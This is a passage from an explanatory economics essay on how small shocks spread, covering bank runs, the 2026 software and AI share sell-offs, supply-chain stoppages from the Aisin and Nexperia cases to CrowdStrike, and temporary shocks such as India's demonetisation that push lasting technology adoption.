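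Silicon Valley Bank announced on 8 March 2023 that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of bonds and planned to raise new capital. Depositors withdrew about $42 billion the next day. The Federal Reserve's review of the failure, published that April, reports that the bank expected another $100 billion of withdrawals on 10 March, the day regulators closed it. The two sums total more than 80 per cent of its deposits. The review attributes the speed of the run to online banking, social media and depositors who knew one another, many of them technology firms and their investors.

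Silicon Valley Bank was less sound than the bank in the model. Rising interest rates had cut the value of the bonds it still held by about $15 billion, nearly as much as its capital of about $16 billion. It could have absorbed those losses over time only if depositors had stayed. The $1.8 billion loss on the bonds it had sold drew attention to this larger one, and about 94 per cent of its deposits were uninsured. On 12 March the authorities guaranteed all the deposits.

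All three cases support Bernanke's argument that vulnerabilities matter more than triggers. In his 2012 speech on the crisis, he listed the private sector's main weaknesses as heavy borrowing, dependence on short-term funds, poor risk management and opaque financial instruments. He argued that a panic can start wherever short-term loans fund assets that are hard to sell and lenders doubt the borrower or fear that other lenders will.

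One example of how a run spreads is the repo market, where firms borrow for short periods against securities. Lenders hold back a margin called a haircut, so with a 2 per cent haircut a firm can borrow $98 against $100 of securities. If nervous lenders raise the haircut to 10 per cent, the firm has to find another $8 or sell. Forced sales lower the price of the securities, which weakens everyone who holds them and leads lenders to demand still larger haircuts. Investors and regulators had believed that the collateral behind these loans made runs unlikely.

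The argument has limits. The triggers of 2008 and 2023 were small compared with the withdrawals, but they gave depositors information about real losses of uncertain size. It is also hard to predict which weak institution will face a run. In 2023, many American banks held bonds that had lost value, and most of those banks survived.

### The software sell-off of February 2026

Unlike a bank's depositors, shareholders cannot demand cash from the company. When some of them sell, no money leaves the company, so a fall in the share price does not close it as a run closes a bank. But the price depends on estimates of profits far into the future, and a small change in those estimates can move it a long way. A standard formula values a share by dividing next year's payout by the return investors require minus the growth they expect. With a required return of 8 per cent and expected growth of 4 per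 cent, a share is worth 25 times next year's payout. If investors lower their growth estimate to 3.1 per cent, it is worth 20.4 times the payout, a fall of 18 per cent, even though the company's current revenue has not changed.

The AI company Anthropic released plug-ins for its office assistant, Claude Cowork, on Friday 30 January 2026. The following Tuesday, shares in Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, fell sharply. Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* gives falls of 14 per cent for the British publisher RELX, about 13 per cent for Wolters Kluwer of the Netherlands and 19.7 per cent for LegalZoom. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost 0.84 per cent. Advertising and video game companies also fell, according to Semafor's *Software stock slide worsens on AI fears* (2026), though the French advertising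 group Publicis had also published its results that day.

Investors had learned little that was new. Goodman reports in *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse* that all eleven plug-ins were open-source and that the legal one covered contract review, compliance tracking and sorting non-disclosure agreements. Damien Behan of the law firm Brodies described it to her as "effectively a set of prompts" that would work with any language model. The launch of Cowork itself had not moved share prices. Michael Kennedy of the law firm Addleshaw Goddard thought the product's polish and Anthropic's brand had drawn investors' attention, since users could already have built something similar.

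Share prices had been falling before the plug-ins came out. Thomson Reuters shares had lost nearly half their value in a year, and a Canadian bank had cut its target price for them from C$300 to C$190 earlier that week (Marchese, 2026, *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business*). The plug-ins triggered selling by investors who already doubted these companies.

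Investors lowered their expectations of future growth. The legal division brought in about half of Thomson Reuters' $1.46 billion of quarterly revenue, and the new tools threatened the division's software for routine work more than its database. Investors also feared that customers with fewer staff would buy fewer software licences, because many suppliers charge per user. Kennedy called the fall "more a bet against future growth than against survival". None of this could have appeared in sales within two trading days.

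It is hard to tell how many people sold because of the plug-ins and how many sold because they expected others to sell. Mike Archibald, a portfolio manager in Toronto, told Reuters that the market sometimes "shoots first and asks questions later". That suggests some imitation, but prices would have been the same if many investors had read the same news and reached the same view. Granovetter's warning about crowds applies here too, since the size of a sell-off is weak evidence of what individual sellers believed.

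Shares recovered some of the loss on 24 February, when Anthropic announced that Cowork would connect to products such as DocuSign, LegalZoom and Salesforce. Thomson Reuters gained 11 per cent and RELX 5.5 per cent. Even if Thomson Reuters had still been at its 3 February closing price, an 11 per cent gain would have recovered only half of that day's fall. Software shares in general kept falling until April.

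US software stocks had recovered by October. Sunil (2026), in *US software stocks hit 2026 highs as AI disruption fears fade*, reports that the S&P 500 software and services index reached its highest level since November 2025 on 6 October, after falling more than 26 per cent between late January and April. Recovering from a 26 per cent fall takes a 35 per cent rise. Forecasts of the sector's earnings growth for 2026 had risen from 13.8 per cent at the end of March to 20.6 per cent. Salesforce, ServiceNow and Accenture reported strong earnings, and several security companies more than doubled in value as customers spent more on protection.

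These figures suggest that February's fears were at least premature, but the price falls may not have been a mistake. The index covers only American companies, so it leaves out RELX, Wolters Kluwer and Toronto-based Thomson Reuters, and its recovery is no evidence about the publishers whose shares fell most. Earnings can also rise while a threat to later sales remains. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management expects the real test to come in the second half of 2027, when new data centres could make AI coding a stronger competitor.

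### AI shares since October 2026

Shares in AI suppliers began to fall just as software shares reached their high. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, hit a record on 6 October. By 20 November it had lost 47.5 per cent of its market value, or more than $2.5 trillion, according to *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026). Over the same weeks, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 17.9 per cent and the S&P 500 11.6 per cent. Nvidia fell 14 per cent on 20 November alone, although it had just reported strong demand and raised its revenue outlook for 2027.

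Several events may have triggered the sell-off. Bomey lists doubts about whether AI spending can last, tighter credit, a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, an investigation into the company's accounting and pressure for stricter controls on chip exports. Voters had also backed bans on new data centres in the November elections. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at an issue price of $83, reached $115.10 and closed the next day at $88.91. One strategist saw that fall as the turning point. Because these events overlapped, daily prices cannot show how much each contributed.

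The fall continued on 4 December, when Nvidia lost another 7.81 per cent, the Nasdaq fell 2.37 per cent and the S&P 500 fell 1.47 per cent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Nvidia had delayed its quarterly report. Media reports had also said that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had revenue of about $50 billion a year, roughly unchanged in two months and nearly 20 per cent below its internal target. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) describes the deeper worry as whether AI can earn enough to justify the spending on chips and data centres.

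The main index of chip companies fell 6.4 per cent on 4 December, but investors did not sell everything connected with AI. Anthropic rose more than 4 per cent to a record, according to *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售！* (2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻. Unlike the February sell-off, this one followed news about actual revenue, at least for OpenAI. By Bernanke's reasoning, whether it harms the wider economy depends on how much of the AI build-out rests on borrowed money and who would bear the losses. The tighter credit on Bomey's list is therefore more worrying than the fall in share prices.

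The price falls are weak evidence of how much people use AI. Thomson Reuters lost nearly a fifth of its value two trading days after the plug-ins came out, before many law firms could have tested them, let alone cancelled a subscription. Nvidia lost 14 per cent in a day while customers were ordering more of its chips than before. Investors can in one day change their forecasts of decades of profit, even when use of the technology has barely changed.

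## Missing parts: how a small fire or a cheap chip stops an industry

A car plant without brake valves stops regardless of what anyone expects, unlike a share price, which falls when investors change their minds. The price of the missing part is a poor guide to the damage, which depends on whether anything else can do the part's job and how long a replacement takes.

### Hulten's theorem

Economists have a standard rule for how far one supplier's trouble affects a whole economy. Charles Hulten proved it in 1978, and Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, write it in a form close to this:

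change in output = sum over all producers of (sales ÷ GDP) × (change in productivity)

GDP is the value of everything a country produces in a year. If a supplier has sales worth 4 per cent of GDP and its productivity falls by 10 per cent, GDP falls by about 0.4 per cent. To a first approximation, nothing else about the supplier affects the size of the fall, including who its customers are and how easily they could buy elsewhere.

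In a competitive market, the price of a product equals the value of the last unit to its buyers. Losing one unit therefore costs the economy about the price of that unit, and losing 1 per cent of a supplier's output costs about 1 per cent of its sales. This estimate works for small losses. After a large loss, buyers may value the remaining units far more than before, and the old price is then too low to measure the damage.

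Baqaee and Farhi compare Walmart with electricity production, each with sales of roughly 4 per cent of American GDP. A shock to electricity would do more harm than an equal shock to Walmart, because few businesses could work without power, while shoppers could go to other stores. Hulten's rule, which is based on sales, would predict equal harm.

Baqaee and Farhi tested a correction on the oil shocks of the 1970s, replacing the supplier's share of GDP before the shock with the average of its shares before and after. Crude oil rose from 1.8 per cent of world GDP in 1972 to 7.6 per cent in 1979, as exporting countries restricted supply and the price went from $3.50 to $31 a barrel. They estimated that the supply of oil fell by 13 per cent relative to trend. Multiplying this loss by the 1972 share gives a fall of 0.23 per cent in world output, while using the average share of 4.7 per cent gives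 0.61 per cent. The 13 per cent is a rough estimate, but the corrected fall in output is about 2.6 times the uncorrected one whatever the loss of oil.

### Halving the supply of a small part

A strict complement is an input that has no substitute, so output stops without it. Suppose a part with sales of 0.02 per cent of GDP goes into the products of an industry worth 3 per cent of GDP, and a fire halves the part's supply. Hulten's rule gives a loss of 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.01 per cent of GDP. But if the part is a strict complement, the industry can make only half as many products, and GDP is 1.5 per cent lower while the shortage lasts, which is 150 times the loss under Hulten's rule. A one-month shortage would cost 0.125 per cent of a year's GDP, less whatever the industry makes up later with overtime.

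Most inputs lie somewhere between these two cases. Economists measure how readily buyers replace one input with another by the elasticity of substitution, here e. Hulten's rule holds exactly when e is 1, and a strict complement has an e of 0. If nobody can move workers or machines to make more of the part, the industry's output as a share of its normal level is

(w × A^((e − 1)/e) + 1 − w)^(e/(e − 1))

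Here A is the share of the part's supply that remains, which is 0.5, and w is the part's weight in the industry, which is 0.02 ÷ 3, or about 0.67 per cent. The formula gives these losses:

| Elasticity of substitution | Fall in the industry's output | Fall in GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.014% |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 0.02% |
| 0.2 | 2.4% | 0.07% |
| 0.1 | 15% | 0.46% |
| 0.05 | 35% | 1.05% |
| 0 | 50% | 1.5% |

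The top row shows 0.014 per cent instead of 0.01 because the exact rule uses logarithms, and halving a quantity lowers its natural logarithm by 0.69. The loss stays small until the elasticity is very low, then climbs steeply. A shortage of a cheap part does little harm if the part is just awkward to replace, but it can halt an industry if customers cannot replace the part at all.

Baqaee and Farhi note that rival firms within a sector are mostly substitutes for one another, so losing one firm usually does less damage than Hulten's rule implies. A firm becomes a strict complement only if its customers cannot switch to a rival before their stocks run out.

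### The 2011 earthquake in Japan

The best evidence on how stoppages spread from firm to firm comes from the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 in north-eastern Japan. The four worst-hit prefectures produced 4.6 per cent of the country's output. Their growth rate fell by 2.2 percentage points, which on its own would have cut national growth by about 0.1 points, but national growth fell by about 0.4 points.

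In *Supply Chain Disruptions*, Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) examined whether links between firms could explain the difference. They used records from the credit-reporting agency Tokyo Shoko Research, which list firms' sales, suppliers and customers. The records contained three years of sales for 750,237 firms and included 20,861 firms with headquarters in the disaster area.

The researchers then counted the links between each remaining firm and the nearest disaster-area firm. A direct customer is one link away, and a customer's customer is two. They compared each group's sales growth with that of firms at least five links away in the same industry and prefecture. They left out every firm in the four prefectures so that damaged roads and buildings would not distort the result. The table shows how many percentage points of growth each group lost in the year after the earthquake.

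| Links from a disaster-area firm | Customers | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

On a similar comparison, firms inside the disaster area lost 3.3 points, so their direct customers elsewhere suffered about as much as they did.

Power cuts seem unlikely to explain the pattern, although the disaster shut down nuclear and conventional power stations. Western Japan runs on a different electrical frequency from the east and lost almost no power, yet direct customers there still lost 4.3 points. The effect vanished when the researchers replaced the real supply links with random ones. It shrank to 2.3 points for both direct customers and direct suppliers when they kept only firms with a single plant, so some of the original effect may come from firms with plants of their own in the disaster area.

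To estimate the effect on the whole country, Carvalho and colleagues built a model of the economy and fitted it to these data. In the model, the disaster cut Japan's growth by 0.47 percentage points in the following year. When they removed all links between the disaster area and the rest of Japan, the cut was 0.21 points, so the links more than doubled the loss of growth.

The figure of 0.47 depends on the assumption that every firm in the area lost 32.5 per cent of its capital, the midpoint of a range from 22 to 43 per cent derived from government estimates. The figure is close to the actual slowdown of 0.4 points, but this is weak confirmation, because Japan's growth had varied by far more than 0.4 points from year to year for other reasons.

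The typical affected firm lost 2 or 3 percentage points of growth, which is small compared with the usual swings in a firm's sales. The national loss was large because so many firms had some link to the area. The average also does not show the losses of the few firms that could find no replacement.

### The Philips fire: Nokia and Ericsson

Two of those firms shared a supplier, Philips, whose chip plant caught fire in March 2000. Lightning started the fire, which lasted less than ten minutes, according to an Economist article reproduced in the blog post *Business continuity planning*. Smoke and soot did more damage than the flames because chip-making needs extremely clean rooms.

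Walker and Wilson (2012), in *Nokia's Supply Chain Management*, report that Nokia and Ericsson together took 40 per cent of the Philips plant's chips and were both about to launch phones that needed them. The plant's managers promised to be back at full speed within days. Nokia had a crisis plan, and the news quickly reached its senior managers. According to Ericsson's own history, Nokia immediately began redesigning its circuit board to depend less on Philips, and its managers went to Philips' head office in Amsterdam to demand extra resources. At Ericsson, the technician who received the news did not tell his superiors until early April. Ericsson then stepped up production of the chips in Sweden, but too late to avoid the shortfall.

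The fire probably explains only part of what followed, though it is often blamed for all of it. The Economist's article links it directly to a loss of over $2 billion in Ericsson's phone division that year. The company's history gives the loss as 24 billion Swedish kronor and adds that Ericsson described half of it as restructuring costs, which leaves a little over $1 billion. The 7 million missing phones would account for all of that only if each had earned a profit of about $150, which is a lot for a mass-market product. At an assumed profit of $50 each, they would have earned $350 million, less than a fifth of the division's total loss.

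Ericsson's phones also had problems of their own. In July 2000 Ericsson's president, Kurt Hellstrom, told CNNfn (2000) that the accident had cut deliveries in the second quarter and would cut them again in the third. But the company also said that its most expensive phones were shrinking as a share of sales. In October the board called for longer battery life, models with built-in aerials and a quick focus on design.

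The $350 million estimate leaves out customers who bought a Nokia that year and never came back, so the fire probably cost more. But the cost would have to be several times higher to explain most of the loss. The fire made a bad year worse for Ericsson, but Walker and Wilson go too far in calling the delay a fatal blow to its independent phone business.

### The Aisin fire: how Toyota's suppliers replaced a valve in days

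On 1 February 1997, a fire destroyed the production lines at a plant in Kariya, Japan, where Aisin Seiki made a small brake valve for Toyota. The valve limits the pressure on a car's rear brakes so that the wheels do not lock. It cost only a few dollars, but Aisin made about 99 per cent of Toyota's supply. Toyota had parts delivered shortly before it needed them and held at most a few days' stock, so it soon had to close almost all its assembly plants in Japan.

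The plants reopened after about two days. *The Toyota Group and the Aisin Fire* (Toshihiro Nishiguchi and Alexandre Beaudet, 1998) describes how more than 200 firms helped to restore supply. Aisin had lost its machines but still had its drawings and engineers. It asked other firms for help within hours and sent them the designs. Toyota's other suppliers and some firms outside the group, including the sewing-machine maker Brother, started making the valve on general-purpose machine tools. These tools were much slower than Aisin's specialised lines, but dozens of firms were using them at once, and the first usable valves arrived within four days of the fire. The firms started work without settling who would pay them or who owned the designs.

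Toyota could not build cars without the brake valve, but it could do without Aisin's plant, because other firms with good machine tools could make the valve once they had the drawings. The Philips chips were harder to replace because they had to be made in a clean room, which a workshop cannot improvise.

Some people cite the episode in defence of buying from a single supplier. The recovery depended on firms that had worked with Toyota for decades and expected to continue, so they had a reason to help before discussing money. A company that changes suppliers every year to get the lowest price could not count on such help. Even so, Toyota lost production of roughly 70,000 cars, more than four days' normal output, though it later made up much of this with overtime.

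### Nexperia: a small share of the market and hundreds of parts per car

Nexperia is a Dutch company, owned by the Chinese group Wingtech, that makes diodes, transistors and simple logic chips. S&P Global estimated in October 2025 that it had about 5 per cent of the world market for basic car components of this kind by revenue. Its share of the number sold was much higher, because each part is so cheap. A car contains hundreds of these components. Theron, Clouet and Cherel, in *Nexperia's outsized influence exposed in system teardowns*, report that the consultancy Yole Group took apart 400 electronic systems from cars and found Nexperia parts in 300 of them, though these parts made up only about 1 per cent of the cost of the chips.

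The shortage began with a political dispute. At the end of September 2025, the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, citing poor governance and the risk of losing supplies in a crisis. On 4 October, China barred Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting certain finished parts without a licence.

Nexperia makes wafers, the discs of silicon that carry the chips, in Hamburg and Manchester. It sent many of them to Dongguan in southern China, where workers packaged and tested the chips. The Dongguan plant handled about 70 per cent of Nexperia's shipments, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). The dispute over control of the company left the Dutch headquarters unable to use the Dongguan plant and the Chinese unit without wafers from Europe.

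A carmaker that swaps even a simple part has to approve the electronic unit again and check that it is safe, and carmakers and their suppliers had to do this for a great many parts at once. S&P Global had expected limited harm because rivals such as Infineon and STMicroelectronics sold interchangeable parts and distributors held some stock.

Honda suffered most visibly. Caixin's *China-Netherlands Tussle Over Nexperia Threatens Global Auto Supply Chain* (2025) reported that Honda halved output at its Ontario plant on 27 October and planned to stop it altogether three days later. Honda also halted a plant in Mexico. According to Automotive Logistics' *Nexperia issues open letter urging "open dialogue" with China unit*, Honda forecast that it would build 110,000 fewer cars in total, at a cost of about ¥150 billion ($969 million). That is about $8,800 for each car not built. Nissan cut production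 by 2,300 cars in two weeks, and the parts maker Bosch reduced working hours at two German plants.

The crisis cost Honda alone the equivalent of nearly half of Nexperia's annual revenue. Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) reports that Nexperia's revenue fell only about 1 per cent in 2025, to $2.04 billion. Applying Hulten's rule to Nexperia's sales would have missed almost all of the damage.

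The dispute stopped some car lines, but not the whole industry. In late October, Volkswagen warned its workers that it might lose production, but it had not lost any by then. SemiMedia reported that some carmakers had found other sources and that Honda expected its North American plants to return to normal after it received more chips. The parts were replaceable, as S&P Global said, but some plants ran out before the replacements arrived.

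### CrowdStrike: one update and 8.5 million computers

Faulty software can stop firms around the world at once. Early on 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent an update to Falcon, a program that watches Windows computers for signs of attack. According to CrowdStrike's analysis, the update called for 21 input values but Falcon supplied only 20, so it read the missing value from memory outside its own data. Falcon runs in the core of Windows, where such an error crashes the whole machine.

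CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it, but many of the others crashed every time they restarted. Technicians had to start these machines in a special mode and delete the faulty file, often one machine at a time.

Microsoft estimated that CrowdStrike's update hit 8.5 million computers, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. Many of the affected computers belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. The insurer Parametrix put the direct losses of the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike's revenue in its previous financial year was about $3 billion.

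A computer works without CrowdStrike's Falcon, so Falcon is not a strict complement in the usual sense. But it could disable the computer, and firms could not do without their computers. A company that listed its essential suppliers by asking which ones it could manage without for a week might well have left CrowdStrike off the list.

Shared dependence also made it harder for firms to help one another. Toyota's other suppliers could make valves because the fire had destroyed only Aisin's lines, but in July 2024 thousands of organisations needed technicians on the same morning. Preparation still made a difference, as it had for Nokia. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while its main American rivals recovered sooner. Delta blamed CrowdStrike, but CrowdStrike and Microsoft pointed to Delta's own systems.

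If CrowdStrike had first sent the faulty update to 1 per cent of the computers it reached, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company has since begun to release such updates in stages.

### How a stoppage ends

A production line stays idle for as long as a replacement takes to arrive, minus the time that stocks cover. Stocks of cheap parts cost little compared with the stoppages they prevent. In the earlier example, a month's stock of a part with sales of 0.02 per cent of GDP would cost about 0.0017 per cent of GDP to buy and, at 10 per cent a year, about 0.00017 per cent to hold. It would last two months if supply halved. Halting half the industry for a month costs 0.125 per cent of GDP, so the stock pays for itself if such a stoppage would otherwise happen more than once in 750 years.

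A month's stock of everything is much harder to justify. If the same industry buys inputs worth 6 per cent of GDP a year, holding a month's supply costs 0.05 per cent of GDP a year, which is worthwhile only if the stoppage would happen more than once every two and a half years. Firms therefore do best to stock the cheap parts they cannot replace, but they have to know which parts those are. Theron and colleagues note that basic components are especially hard to trace, because documents alone often do not show whose parts a system contains.

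Stocks can also run out faster than planned when worried buyers all order at once. Caixin reported that a rush for alternatives to Nexperia's parts had emptied distributors' shelves and pushed up prices.

A second supplier helps if the customer has already approved its parts and it has capacity to spare. Carmakers promised to diversify after the chip shortage of 2021, but in October 2025 the head of their European association, Sigrid de Vries, said the risk "cannot be mitigated down to zero" (Beardsley 2025, *European carmakers face Nexperia chip supply shock*). Spare capacity has since become scarcer. In November 2026 Nexperia's interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, described the company as "totally oversubscribed" (Claims Journal 2026, *Chipmakers Warn AI Demand Is Creating Bottlenecks in Automotive Supply Chain*). Some of its competitors had moved production from basic car chips to parts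 for AI data centres, and carmakers were short of chips again, though there had been no fire or new export ban.

Redesign takes longest, but it can remove the dependence altogether. Nokia did this with one circuit board. Nexperia's Chinese unit had to find a new source of wafers, and announced a complete local supply chain for two product types after 330 days, according to DIGITIMES's *Nexperia China rebuilds 12-inch local supply chain after 330 days* (2026). Meanwhile, the Dutch side arranged for other factories to do the work Dongguan had done.

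Estimates of the elasticity of substitution are also higher over longer periods. Carvalho and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 1.18 between the inputs that Japanese firms bought over one year. They cite another study of the earthquake that found 0.20 to 0.62 over a quarter, and a study of Indian factories that found 4.7 to 8 over seven years. The three studies cover different countries and group inputs differently, so time is not the only difference between them. But the experience of Nexperia's customers fits this pattern. In October 2025 some of them could not build cars without its parts, and by September 2026 its Chinese unit was selling some parts made from the new wafers for less than the old versions.

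## Temporary shocks that move people to an existing technology

Nexperia's customers had to look for new parts because the old ones had stopped coming. A shortage of something familiar can also push people towards a technology they had ignored, and some of them keep using it after the shortage ends. India ran short of banknotes for about three months from November 2016, and many shopkeepers started to take payments through a phone app. The app, the phones and the bank accounts already existed before the shortage, and use of the app had not fallen back by June 2017.

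### How a short push can have a lasting effect

Suppose that a shop can take payments through an app, and that using it brings a gain of

a + b × s

Here s is the share of people already using the app, and a is the gain that does not depend on anyone else. The number b is the strength of the network effect, the gain each user gets from there being more users. Using the app costs c, in money and trouble. A shop does better with the app when a + b × s is greater than c, or in other words when

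s > (c − a) / b

The right-hand side is the tipping point, the share of users above which adoption keeps growing without further help. With a = 2, b = 10 and c = 5, it is 30 per cent. If 10 per cent use the app, a new user gains 3 at a cost of 5, so nobody else joins. If 35 per cent use it, a new user gains 5.5, so everyone has a reason to join. Once everyone has joined, each gains 12. Below the tipping point, no shop gains by moving alone, even though all of them would be better off if they moved together.

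Now suppose that cash becomes scarce and that this raises a from 2 to 5. Using the app then pays whatever other people do, but shops take time to get round to it. If 15 per cent of the remaining non-users join in each month of the shortage, the share of users rises like this:

| Share using the app before the shortage | After one month | After two months | After three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23.5% | 35.0% | 44.7% |
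| 2% | 16.7% | 29.2% | 39.8% |

When cash returns, a drops back to 2 and the tipping point is 30 per cent again. After a two-month shortage, a town that started at 10 per cent has passed the tipping point, and use keeps rising. A town that started at 2 per cent is just short of it, so shops there begin to drop the app. Neither town passes the tipping point after a one-month shortage, but both do after three months.

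If b were zero, a shortage of any length would have only a temporary effect, because the gain would return to 2 while the cost stayed at 5. However, if people bore the cost only once, when they set up the app, existing users might stay, but no new users would join.

The example treats all shops as alike, whereas each person in Granovetter's crowd had a different threshold. It also assumes that shops look only at how many others use the app today. A shop that expects others to join may adopt the app before the tipping point.

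### India's banknotes

Crouzet, Gupta and Mezzanotti (2023), in *Shocks and Technology Adoption*, tested these ideas on India's "demonetisation". On the evening of 8 November 2016, Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced that the 500- and 1,000-rupee notes, which made up 86.4 per cent of the value of currency in circulation, would stop being legal tender at midnight. People had until 30 December to deposit them. The central bank had not printed many new notes because the plan was secret, and it limited withdrawals. Currency in circulation fell by almost half in November, and cash was generally available again by February 2017.

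People could still spend the money in their bank accounts by card, cheque or phone. The researchers used data from India's largest mobile wallet company, whose app let customers pay by scanning a code in the shop. A shop needed only a phone and a bank account, and small shops paid no fees. The number of payments grew by more than 150 per cent in the first week and by around 100 per cent a week in the first month. Growth slowed when cash returned, but apart from a small dip in early February, use did not fall. Central bank figures show that mobile wallets kept growing quickly until at least the end of 2019.

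The government was also promoting electronic payments, so national totals cannot show that the cash shortage caused all of these changes. Crouzet and colleagues compared 512 districts to isolate the effect of the shortage. New notes reached the public through selected bank branches called currency chests, and people waited longer for cash where the banks with chests held a smaller share of local deposits. In districts one standard deviation more exposed to the shortage, the value of app payments rose by 55 per cent more and the number of shops using the app by 20 per cent more. Households in the more exposed districts also cut their spending, so a local boom cannot explain the extra payments.

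The best evidence for a network effect is that new shops kept joining at a higher rate in the more exposed districts through the spring of 2017, after cash had returned. A one-off set-up cost could explain why existing users stayed, but not why new shops kept joining.

The response was also weaker in districts farther from the nine cities where more than 500 shops already used the app before November 2016. Each extra 50 kilometres cut the growth in the value of payments by about 19 per cent, in a comparison of districts in the same state that allows for their distance from the state capital. Distance from the nine cities did not predict changes in the use of mobile phones, bank accounts or online loans, which suggests that the result does not simply reflect a greater liking for new technology near large cities. Crouzet, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found in *Demographics and Technology Diffusion*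 that Indian businesses with younger customers had more reason to accept mobile payments, because people are less inclined to use them as they get older.

Crouzet and colleagues estimated the network effect with a model in which shops look ahead when deciding whether to use the app. By the end of May 2017, the share of small shops using it had risen by about 6.5 percentage points. Without the network effect, the model gives a rise about 3 points smaller, so they attribute 45 per cent of the rise to that effect. The estimate depends on how long the shortage influenced shopkeepers. If its influence lasted almost three times as long as they assumed, the network effect would account for about 25 per cent of the rise.

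The estimates also imply a tipping point. A shop on the app earns 2.6 per cent less than a cash shop if no others use it, and 3.6 per cent more if they all do. Earnings are equal when about 42 per cent of shops (2.6 ÷ 6.2) use the app. Adoption rose by an average of 6.5 points from close to zero, so India as a whole was still far below that level in mid-2017. But the fitted model has a standard deviation across districts of 18.6 points, almost three times the average rise, so a minority of districts probably account for much of the growth.

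The length of the shortage mattered more than its depth. In the model, a shortage that faded in one month instead of three would have raised use by only about 1 point, while one half as deep would have raised it by about 4.5 points. A shortage half as deep that lasted twice as long would have produced about 20 per cent more adoption than the real one. The standard deviation across districts was 19.9 points for this longer shortage and 18.6 for the real one, so the results do not support Crouzet and colleagues' statement in their introduction that the longer shortage would have narrowed the differences between districts.

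The cash shortage increased use of the app but also harmed the economy. Crouzet and colleagues cite an estimate that it cut output by about 3 per cent, and they found that households in the most exposed districts temporarily spent less, mainly on things like recreation. The government had aimed to identify people who held large amounts of undeclared cash, but 99.3 per cent of the cancelled notes by value ended up in banks. The researchers do not claim that the policy did more good than harm.

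### Debit cards in Mexico

Demonetisation affected shops and customers at once, so it is hard to tell how one group influenced the other. *Financial Technology Adoption* (Higgins, 2022) studies a shock that reached only some customers. Between 2009 and 2012, the Mexican government gave about one million debit cards to poor households that already received cash benefits through bank accounts. In the typical town, the share of households with a card rose from 36 to 54 per cent in one week.

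Corner shops responded by installing card terminals. The number with one rose by 3 per cent within two months and by 18 per cent within two years, compared with towns that had not yet received the cards. If 26 per cent of a town's corner shops had terminals at the start, which was the urban average, an 18 per cent increase took the share to about 31 per cent. The number of supermarkets with terminals did not change, because nearly all of them already had one.

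Customers who had not received a government card then began getting cards from other banks. The number of these cards rose by 19 per cent within about six months and by 28 per cent within two years. Within a year, 63 per cent of households in the typical town had a card, an increase that took about six years in both China and the United States. The richest fifth of households moved about 13 per cent of their supermarket spending to corner shops, whose sales rose.

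Higgins also asked shop owners in similar towns how a terminal would affect their profits. Only 11 to 16 per cent expected a larger gain than shops made after the cards arrived. These low expectations were partly correct, since a terminal is worth less where few customers have cards, but owners also seemed to underestimate how many new customers it would bring.

The Mexican government did not take the cards back, so this case cannot show that use outlasts a temporary push. It does show the feedback that the tipping-point model relies on, in which adoption spreads from customers to shops and then to other customers.

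### Learning from a strike

A temporary shock can also have a lasting effect without a network effect, if people discover they were wrong about an existing option. In February 2014, a two-day strike closed 171 of the 270 London Underground stations for at least part of the time. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, used travel-card records to follow 18,113 regular commuters before and after the strike.

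Some of these commuters had made the same morning journey on every working day the researchers checked before the strike. By 14 February, those whom the strike had forced to try another route were about 5 percentage points more likely than the rest to have changed their route. All the old routes were open again, so those who switched must have preferred their new ones.

There were two pieces of evidence that commuters had lacked information. People were more likely to switch if they lived where the Underground map distorts distances most, and there were signs that the same was true of those on slow lines. The official map is a diagram, and one estimate puts the correlation between its distances and real ones at only 0.22.

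Commuters forced to try another route during the strike lost about 4.5 minutes per journey, or 18 minutes over four journeys. Afterwards they saved about 20 seconds per journey on average, including the great majority who went back to their old route. With two journeys a day, the average commuter would have made up the lost time in 27 working days. But the data cover only six working days after the strike, so nobody knows how long the saving lasted.

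Larcom and colleagues conclude that people experiment too little when nothing forces them to. They calculate that sticking with a familiar route would make sense only if trying the best untried one cost a commuter more than £380, so they argue that the effort of searching cannot explain why commuters had not found a better route earlier. The £380 figure assumes that a saving of 40 seconds a day lasts four years, and that commuters value their time as highly as surveys of life satisfaction suggest.

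### Remote work after 2020

The pandemic forced a much larger shift to existing technology. Video calls, laptops and shared documents were in wide use before 2020, but Americans worked only about 5 to 7 per cent of paid days at home. That share rose to around 60 per cent in the spring of 2020. *Why Working from Home Will Stick* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2021) surveyed more than 30,000 Americans and forecast that it would settle at about 20 per cent. The forecast was, if anything, too low, as their continuing survey has put the share at roughly a quarter since 2023, including in 2025.

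Their explanation combines learning with coordination. Many people found working from home better than they had expected, as the London commuters did with their new routes. Workers had also already spent an average of 15 hours and $561 equipping themselves to work from home. The stigma faded too, because an employee who asked to work from home in 2019 risked looking less committed than colleagues in the office, and that risk was smaller once most of those colleagues had worked from home themselves.

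More than half of the increase in remote work had disappeared by 2023. Jobs that were hard to do at home returned to the workplace, and many employers settled on two or three days a week in the office. The lasting increase was about a third of the increase at the peak.

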